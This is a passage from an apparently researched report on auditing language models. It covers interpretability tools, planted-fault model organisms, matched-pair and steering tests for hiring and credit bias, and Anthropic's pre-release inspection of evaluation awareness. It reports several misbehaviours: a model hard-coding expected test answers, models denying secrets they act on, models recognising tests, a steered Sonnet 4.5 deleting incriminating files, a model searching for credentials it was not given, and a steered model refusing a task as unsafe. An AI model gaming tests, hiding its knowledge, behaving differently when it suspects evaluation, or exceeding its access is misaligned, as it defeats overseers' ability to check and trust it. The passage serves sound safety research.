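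Evidence from inside the model can help the agent decide what to ask about. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. The SAE features had labels about AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

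In another case, a model given an impossible programming problem wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Checking a hypothesis is much easier than picking the right one from a very large number of possibilities.

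The agent sometimes made little use of its tool. It never tried unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could prefill the model's answer, it often used words the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent. The researchers gave it transcripts from Petri, an auditing program that had already held long conversations with each model. With the transcripts, the agent noticed models that agreed with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it noticed models that withheld information to protect animals in 37 runs, down from 60. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the models about a third as often. Steering the models towards honesty wasted the agent's time, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

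The human blue team had a similar problem when its probe pointed to Cedar but the team could not tell whether to trust it. Better agents may close some of the gap, since Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Until then, showing that a tool's output contains the answer is weak evidence that auditors with the tool will find it.

### Secrets that a model uses but does not state

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word without writing it. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, without revealing what the instructions meant. A third gave advice suited to a man or a woman but denied knowing the user's gender.

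A smaller language model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling the answer with words such as "My secret is:" worked best. This method and a variant in which the audited model wrote the user's side of the conversation succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender. All methods did poorly on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed.

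SAEs and the logit lens also helped with the instructions and the user's gender, but less than prefilling. They worked better when the auditor asked the model ordinary questions. The model has to use a woman's gender to give her health advice, so that information should be present in its activations. It may not need the information to refuse a direct question about it. An auditor therefore has to record activations while the model is doing something that depends on the secret.

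Cywiński and colleagues also checked whether the tools were detecting what the models had learned in the secret training. They gave the auditor the same kind of evidence from the original models, before that training. This evidence did not help, except with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

Black-box methods can also compete on another auditing task, finding unexpected differences in behaviour between two models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method in which a language model described the differences did about as well as one based on SAEs.

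### When looking inside beats asking

A white-box tool may appear useful only because nobody asked the model a good question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling a model's statements about its own decisions.

One experiment used 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether to buy a car given its price, colour and age. Each model followed a decision rule based on one to four of these facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions with the true rule, a third learned to explain them with a false rule based on entirely different facts, and a third learned no explanations.

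An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. It could also have one extra source of information, either the model's explanation or the output of a white-box tool. This table gives the average accuracy of its predictions, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 2 points either side of each figure:

| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
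|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When models gave true explanations, no white-box tool did better than asking the model. When explanations were absent or false, gradient attribution and relevance patching, a more elaborate form of it, scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the ten examples alone. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing, which tries to map how a model reaches its output, made little difference in any column.

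Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case, and Y the model's decision on it. Let Acc\*(D, V) be the highest accuracy anyone could reach when predicting Y from D, V and X, and let Acc\*(D, V, W) be the highest accuracy with W as well. Then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

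The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures the average amount by which learning W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X.

The difference cannot be negative because an ideal auditor can ignore a useless tool. The upper limit holds because a tool can improve predictions only by changing the auditor's estimate of how likely each decision is. Pinsker's inequality bounds the average size of these changes in terms of the information W provides.

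Suppose D and V leave an auditor with no idea whether the loan model will approve a new applicant, so the best possible accuracy is 50 per cent. The tool's output raises the probability of approval to 70 per cent in half of cases and lowers it to 30 per cent in the other half. The auditor predicts the likelier decision and is right 70 per cent of the time, a gain of 20 points. The uncertainty, measured with natural logarithms, falls from 0.693 to 0.611, so the mutual information is 0.082. The formula then gives an upper limit of about 0.20 on the gain in accuracy, almost exactly the gain in this example. If the auditor already knew the model's exact rule from its explanation, the mutual information would be zero and no tool could improve the predictions.

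The theorem describes an ideal auditor, who never does worse with more information, but Sheshadri and colleagues' agent did worse with some tools. The main experiment also doesn't directly measure the quantity in the theorem, since the auditor received either the explanation or a tool's output, not both. It shows that a true explanation is a better source of information than these tools, but not whether the tools would add anything to it.

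Gradient methods probably helped because they track how a model uses each fact. Zhong and colleagues analysed what determined the importance scores each tool gave to facts about the cars. For relevance patching, whether a fact was part of the decision rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation, beyond what the fact itself and its value explained. For the logit lens, it accounted for 2 per cent, while which fact it was accounted for 47 per cent. The logit lens scores mostly reflected whether the input mentioned, say, colour, regardless of whether the model used colour to decide.

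Even the best tools performed poorly on more complicated rules. When a rule used four facts and the model had learned no explanations, every method was between 57 and 61 per cent accurate. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor, but its best version scored only 1 or 2 points higher than relevance patching.

### Planted faults may be unusually easy to find

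All these results come from models that researchers fine-tuned to have faults, often by training them on one narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such narrow training can make a fault unrealistically visible.

Researchers ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on ordinary web text, recorded the activations for the first five tokens, and calculated the average difference in activations between each fine-tuned model and its original. They then translated this difference into words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had learned false facts about baking from invented documents. Its difference translated into words that included "culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with food. When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista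 and a quantum physicist, it began to write about baking cakes.

An AI agent that received this evidence identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without it did so for 39 per cent, even though it could send 50 prompts to both versions of a model. But an auditor can use this method only with a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

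Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by favouring baking in every context. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of the activations with the original model's. The three fine-tuned models became worse at predicting the training documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

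Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker. The kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. A method that easily finds a planted fault may therefore miss one that developed during normal training.

This problem made white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word in an early draft of Cywiński and colleagues' work. The researchers later trained the secret-word and gender models on ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret material.

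Szablewski and colleagues gave each of several small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come mainly from the training method.

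An auditor using activation oracles identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time on average. This fell to about 11 per cent when the researchers instead worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. They also trained new models to imitate the outputs of models that already had a quirk. The auditor identified the quirk in these new models 16 per cent of the time on average, but only about 6 per cent of the time when the imitated model had learned its quirk from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

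Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues recommend, was not a reliable remedy. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made quirks much harder to find in two, made them much easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another. A tool's score on one set of planted faults may therefore be of little use for predicting its score on another set, let alone on a natural fault. However, these models had only about a billion weights each, and larger models with more serious faults may behave differently.

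Planting faults can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that narrow training had damaged the models in *Pando*. The models scored 14 per cent below the original on a test of conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. When they retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the tool's poor results, but this is only a correlation. In a separate set of models with planted medical biases, those with better general abilities showed clearer evidence of one bias but fainter evidence of another.

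Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in unrelated conversations, because doing so changed the style of the models' reasoning. They suggest moving the fine-tuned weights partway back towards the original ones. This restored much of the original model's ability, and moving them a fifth of the way back did not weaken the planted behaviour in the example they traced.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) learn a dictionary of features from four models, then train a separate SAE on whatever the dictionary cannot reconstruct in a fifth. Anything peculiar to the fifth model should appear in this remainder. In all six runs, the feature for a planted objective, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, ranked first. An ordinary SAE and another method for comparing models did not achieve this on the one model family where Wu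 and Che tested them. But the planted objectives came from small, narrow fine-tunes, which may have made them easier to find.

### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers can also test an auditing tool on odd behaviour that arose unintentionally. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, using a method that relies on training, as the blue team's most successful test did.

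The auditor trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allows only a small fraction of the adjustable weights to change. A model that already has the tendency should need only a small change to show the behaviour, because it doesn't have to learn it from scratch. The auditor then divides the strength of the behaviour after this limited training by its strength after unrestricted training. A result near 1 suggests that the model already had the tendency.

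The researchers first planted five behaviours that appeared only when a model's instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting methods could not distinguish these models from harmless ones, but limited training could, even though the auditor did not know what triggered the behaviour. This training also distinguished seven of Sheshadri and colleagues' models from the original model, although Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their planted behaviour clearly.

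They then tested the method on Qwen3.6, a publicly available model with 35 billion weights. A large search by other researchers had found that the model sometimes reported running code when it had not, but had found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the adjustable weights in use, the ratio was 0.64 for the false reports about code and zero for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Google's Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that do not.

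An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers a behaviour, but still has to suspect the behaviour and write examples of it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit. They also chose natural behaviours that other researchers had already found, so it is unclear how often the method would lead an auditor to a fault nobody knew about.

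## Checking for discrimination

Economists tested human employers for discrimination long before anyone applied the same behavioural test to language models. Interpretability researchers have since built a white-box test for it. Few other ethical faults have both kinds of test, so discrimination is a good case for comparing them.

### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, an examiner submits two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compares the decisions. Suppose the bank submits 1,000 pairs in which one name is distinctively White and the other distinctively Black:

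| | Black-sounding name approved | Black-sounding name refused |
|---|---|---|
| **White-sounding name approved** | 600 | 40 |
| **White-sounding name refused** | 20 | 340 |

The approval rates are 64 per cent and 62 per cent, a gap of 2 percentage points. Only the pairs with different decisions affect this gap, so it is also

gap = (b − c) / n

where b is the 40 pairs in which only the White-sounding name succeeded, c is the 20 in which only the Black-sounding name did, and n is 1,000. If names made no difference on average, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how surprising their difference is:

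(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 19² / 60 ≈ 6.0

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time, so the bank has fairly good evidence of bias.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job postings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. A field experiment with 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Seven clearly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Two others did so on weaker evidence, and four had no significant gap.

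Names can affect many decisions even when the average gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 3.01 points, but changing the name changed its decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average. Some probably reflected the particular names rather than race, but a candidate could still lose an interview because of their name.

The result also depends on which outcome and which group the examiner chooses. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models it tested rated women as more hirable but recommended lower pay for them. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) studied 29 models across 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than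 White ones, but disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. The researchers compared ten of these models with versions from before that training and found that the training had made the first two effects about five times as large and the disability penalty about two and a half times as large.

### Proxies and realistic settings

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested two ways to reduce gender bias in how five models scored Japanese résumés. On average, the models scored résumés with women's names 0.16 points higher than those with men's names on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but GPT-4o then refused to process 42 per cent of the requests.

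Details other than names can also signal group membership. The 18 models in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) inferred ethnicity from the languages on anonymised résumés and gender from the hobbies. A test that changes only the name misses these proxies, and an examiner can test only the proxies they think of.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model read 30 sample applications and proposed features that might affect decisions. The researchers' program then wrote versions of many applications with and without each feature, and compared the results. It found, for example, that two Gemma 3 models approved more loans when applicants wrote formally or had good English. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to apply certain biases, the program caught 85 per cent of them. But the program cannot find a bias that the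 first model doesn't propose.

A model that passes a simple test can also fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates for an information technology job, using 111 real résumés with different names. The four instructions they tried against bias worked well when the prompt contained little else besides the résumé. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With details from Meta's page, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from about 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

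The commercial models' bias disappeared when they had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing Meta's language about diversity, a plausible cause of the bias, made little difference. An employer who had run only the simple test would have had no reason to expect these results.

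Arcuschin and colleagues later tested seven models on the same set of résumés and found biases in the same directions, in five models for gender and five for race. The gaps were smaller, at 3 to 5 points, perhaps because these models always reasoned before deciding.

### Shifting the attribute inside the model

In a white-box audit, the examiner steers the model along a direction that represents the attribute itself and measures how the decision changes. The aim is to avoid having to list every proxy for the attribute.

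Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, found their gender direction with sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes. For race, they used texts in African American Language and mainstream English. They then removed explicit mentions of the attribute from the test cases where they could, and replaced each activation h with

h′ = h − ρu + λv

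Here v is the direction the researchers found, u is the same direction with length 1, and ρ is how far the activation already lies from a neutral point along that direction. Subtracting ρu removes the information about the attribute that came from the application. They varied λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and fitted a straight line to the model's outputs. The slope of this line is the model's sensitivity to the attribute. In the loan example, Model A's approval score falls by 0.2 for each unit along the Eastside direction, while Model B's doesn't change.

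Cyberey and colleagues tested six open models with seven or eight billion weights, including ones specialised in law, finance and medicine. The models judged defendants based on something the defendants had said, rated loan applicants, chose university applicants and answered medical exam questions. In admissions and medicine, both the matched-pair test and steering mostly found differences below 1 point, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere. In some of the credit and court cases, steering found much more bias than the matched-pair test did.

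The researchers checked their credit results with another behavioural test, which used first names instead of stating the applicant's gender. The table gives the difference in the probability of a "bad credit" rating, in percentage points. Negative numbers favour women:

| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
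| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

For Llama, steering pointed to a real bias that the first behavioural test nearly missed. For the finance model, steering and the test using names showed bias in the same direction, whereas the first test showed it in the opposite direction. These results are the best evidence that the white-box audit can add something. But the close match for Llama depends on using only the most strongly gendered names. When the researchers included slightly less gendered names, the gap fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

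To check whether steering disturbed the model's use of other information, they also calculated how much of the variation in credit ratings came from facts such as credit history and length of employment. For the most influential facts, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, whereas adding names changed them by up to 0.07. A second gender direction, from a different set of texts, gave results with the same signs.

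### Editing race and gender out of a decision

Examiners can use the same kind of direction to reduce a bias. Karvonen and Marks took race and gender directions from a set of invented scenarios and moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

h′ = h − (h·u − m)u

Here u is the direction, with length 1, and m is the midpoint. In the loan example, the two applicants with equal incomes have activations (2.2, 1.6) and (1, 0). Their positions along the Eastside direction are 2.6 and 0.6, so m is 1.6. The edit turns both activations into (1.6, 0.8), so Model A gives both applicants a score of 0.8 instead of 0.6 and 1.0. Model A can no longer treat them differently, but the edit has lowered one score as well as raising the other.

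Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer of four open models. It reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in every case, including in realistic settings where instructions had failed. It also reduced the bias when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. The directions came from other texts, so they apparently captured something more general than a list of names.

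The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The résumés covered only one field, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions.

No one seems to have independently replicated the edit, and related work is less encouraging. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found how a small Gemma model represented race while making university admissions decisions. Editing that representation cut the model's bias in hiring by 63 per cent. The same approach did not meaningfully reduce bias in new settings with Llama 3.2, and they concluded that developers would probably have to tailor such edits to each task. An employer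 who uses such an edit should therefore repeat the matched-pair test afterwards, with realistic applications.

### Does sensitivity mean discrimination?

Suppose steering towards "female" changes a model's loan decisions. It is tempting to conclude that the model discriminates by gender in use, but that also depends on the applications. If the model's score changes steadily along the direction, then roughly

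gap in scores = slope × difference between the groups' average positions

Model A has a slope of −0.2, so the 2-unit difference between the two applicants produces the gap of −0.4 between their scores. If applications contained only a faint hint of the district and the difference were 0.1 units, the gap would be −0.02 and would affect only applicants already within 0.02 of the cutoff.

A steering audit measures how much a model's output changes for a given amount of steering, but the examiner chooses that amount. Cyberey and colleagues set their scale using the texts from which they took the direction, and they acknowledge that these texts may not resemble the applications in a real audit. Sentences full of gender stereotypes may push a model further than a loan application would, so the 5.1 points for Llama are not a forecast of the gap between male and female borrowers.

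A model can represent groups differently on a trait that affects its decisions, yet show no significant difference in how it treats them. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for a person's expertise in three small models and used it in a hiring task. Steering along this direction had large effects. For example, Llama 3 8B normally accepted 95 per cent of candidates, but only 41 per cent when steered towards "novice". Candidates' positions along the direction also varied by race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

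Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the bias in a model's representations. They may be right, and the internal differences could matter in another setting. But they may also have been too small to change many decisions, or something else in the model may have offset them. The candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so even a direction with a strong effect under steering did not reliably predict whom the model hired.

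The direction may also represent traits other than the attribute. A gender direction derived from stereotyped sentences could include caution or confidence, and a lender might respond to these traits in a man as well. Checking that steering leaves credit history unchanged doesn't rule this out.

The court task shows how much depends on the way a model learns of someone's race. These are the differences in conviction rates, in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning more convictions for Black defendants:

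| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, first direction | Steering, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul 7B (law) | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues see the agreement between the two steering columns as evidence that their method is more robust. The method is more consistent about the direction of bias, but the legal model's sensitivity fell by three-quarters when they changed the source texts. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, every model convicted Black defendants less often, the opposite of what steering suggested. If a court used these models on cases where the prompt stated race and relied on the steering result, it would have the direction of the bias wrong.

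The inference is also unsafe the other way round, because steering may have no effect simply because the examiner found a poor direction.

A steering result is therefore best used to identify attributes worth testing more thoroughly, as with gender in Llama's credit ratings. The examiner should then vary realistic signs of the attribute in realistic applications and count the decisions that change. If none change, the sensitivity may still be worth monitoring, but it would be premature to call it discrimination in practice.

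### Which standard of fairness?

Even a complete account of how a model decides would not determine whether its decisions are fair. The bank's income model approves every high earner, whatever their group. If 80 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another are high earners, the approval rates will differ by 30 percentage points, even though changing an applicant's group never changes the decision. The model meets a standard of equal treatment but not one of equal approval rates. Editing out the group direction would not reduce the gap, because the model doesn't use it.

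People also disagree about how to judge the biases that researchers have found. Gao and colleagues consider a preference for Black candidates to be as unfair as one for White candidates. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought* questioned whether a bias towards Black and female candidates was a failure of training, because it seemed to match the developers' aims. Researchers might learn how training produced the preference by looking inside the model, but not whether an employer should want it.

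Wang and colleagues point out that American disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation rather than merely identical treatment. A model that ignored disability would pass a matched-pair test, but could still penalise a candidate for a gap in employment caused by illness. Someone has to choose the standard before an examiner can say which of the model's internal dependencies count as faults.

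### What people are entitled to be told

People turned down by a model sometimes have a legal right to know why. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check for a phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not.

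The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision. High-risk uses include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that an amendment has postponed the Act's rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

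The United States has no general right of this kind. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. A Colorado law on automated decisions, signed on 14 May 2026, goes further by requiring companies to explain adverse outcomes within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). The law also drops an earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes.

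The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the rules must clarify what companies have to disclose after an adverse outcome.

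The reasons a model writes for its decisions are unreliable, though they are the easiest ones for a company to give. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never acknowledged either. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples, the same model refused a loan, citing the applicant's debts. When they changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion, it approved the loan and explained that good credit outweighed the same debts. An applicant who received the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

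A company can give a more reliable answer by changing the application and running the model again. If the model consistently approves the loan when the debt is €5,000 lower, the company can truthfully tell the applicant that lower debt would have changed the result. This is close to what the Court of Justice described, and it needs only black-box access. But it doesn't show that debt was the main reason, because a different name might have changed the result too. Steering and attribution can suggest other factors to test, but no current method can guarantee a complete and faithful list of a language model's reasons. A lender that needs such a list would do better to score applications with a readable table of points.

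## Inspection of internals before release

A company whose product is a language model cannot replace it with a table of points, as a bank can, so it has to decide whether to release the model with whatever checks it has. Developers of large models usually publish a system card with each release, which reports what they tested and found. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) included an investigation of the model's internals, which the company called an initial effort, and its later cards have continued the practice. Nobody planted the faults that these inspections look for, so the results are closer to real use than those from experiments with model organisms, but harder to check. The inspections have concentrated on evaluation awareness.

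### How recognising a test undermines it

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the high-stakes situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of the tests, an auditor will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

(1 − q) × 5%

If q is 80 per cent, the observed rate of misbehaviour is 1 per cent. An auditor who runs 100 tests then has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with less than 1 per cent if the model had recognised none of the tests. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

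Sometimes a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, so the auditor can at least see the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this so often in scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime that Anthropic decided not to report the full results. The company did not trust these scenarios to show how the model would behave in real situations, according to a passage from its system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

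But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so researchers look for this unverbalised awareness in the model's activations.

### Finding the representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one, both from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer, ran both versions on the same material, and ranked the SAE's features by how much stronger they were on average in the final version.

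One set of material consisted of "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. The feature that grew most on these scenarios responded to fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text, fiction and discussions of AI safety were also among the ten that grew most on at least one test of misbehaviour. The features barely changed on ordinary documents. The researchers measured the features only on the honeypot prompts, not on the model's answers, so the growth could not simply be a response to the model's own remark that it was in a test.

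Some ambiguity remains because the honeypots were machine-written fiction, and a feature for fiction might respond to their style even if the model did not conclude that it was being tested. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training.

A second method needs no SAE. Before a language model chooses its next word, it gives every candidate a score. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between the scores of two models:

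amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the older model gives "test" a score of 1 and the newer one gives it 2, setting α to 1 raises the score to 3. When Anthropic exaggerated the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in this way, the amplified model more often mentioned being tested, and often did so earlier in its answer. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 wrote nothing about a test, but the amplified model described the situation as designed to put it under pressure. This partly confirms the SAE finding with different evidence, the models' output probabilities, although the amplified model is not the one people use.

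### Making a test seem real

The researchers then tried to suppress this awareness by steering the model away from each of 14 directions in turn, at every token. Four directions were the features above, six were other features related to fiction, tests and illusion, and four came from pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might describe an AI undergoing a test and the other an AI having an ordinary conversation.

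Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in three sets of tests when left alone. The effect of steering depended on the set:

| Test | Answers that mention being tested, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

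In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 played a company's assistant that had been sharing confidential techniques with students. A check was about to expose this, but the assistant could delete the files during a maintenance period without leaving a record. The model normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from testing and towards ordinary conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

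The honeypot result is fairly strong. The highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect, but Anthropic also steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features of the same size, and these produced no misaligned actions. The result for research sabotage is much weaker. By the rule of three, 50 trials with no bad actions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, so one or a few bad actions after steering may not mean that steering changed anything.

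In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of bad behaviour. For example, the model went along with a mining operation that was poisoning villagers' water. It mostly complied with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even then, tests would overstate how well the model behaves when it does not recognise a test.

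Anthropic concluded that awareness explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage tests. The sabotage figure supports a real improvement, but the honeypot figure adds little evidence because 9 and 11 failures in 100 are too close to tell apart.

Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* also disagreed about how much the model's awareness of being tested explained its behaviour. One argued that awareness could not be the main cause, because some tests were identical to situations the model could easily meet in use, so it could not know that it was being tested. Another replied that this was weak evidence, since a scheming model would usually do best to misbehave only very rarely.

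Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and does not say that the steering results changed that decision. It used the results to judge how far to trust its tests, and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release assessment.

### What else the steering may have changed

A direction labelled "fake or suspicious content" may also affect other behaviour. A model that is worse at detecting fakes might also be worse at detecting a fraudulent request, and so comply with it whether or not it treats the situation as a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions could combine awareness with ethical behaviour, but considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features' most typical examples refer to right and wrong. The comparison with random directions shows that an arbitrary change of the same size is harmless, but not that this particular change affects only awareness.

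The steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the students' files without discussing it, which is unusual for models related to Sonnet 4.5 when they misbehave without steering. Anthropic excluded garbled answers, but it had chosen the steering strengths by trial and error to get the largest effect that left the model coherent.

The researchers also ran a check without steering, using 1,000 answers to the honeypots from the early version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among answers that did not mention a test, the strength of the awareness features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This fits the steering result, but the features explained only a small part of the variation.

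Later work at Anthropic gives another reason to be cautious about feature labels. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a coding session in which the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Anthropic steered the model along a feature for unsafe and risky code, and the searching decreased both when it steered against the feature and when it steered moderately toward it. Steered against the feature, the model worked on the task by ordinary means, but steered toward it, the model called the task unsafe and refused. The feature seems to represent both risky actions and disapproval of them, so nobody could have predicted from its label alone which way the behaviour would change.

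### A model whose behaviour in use is known

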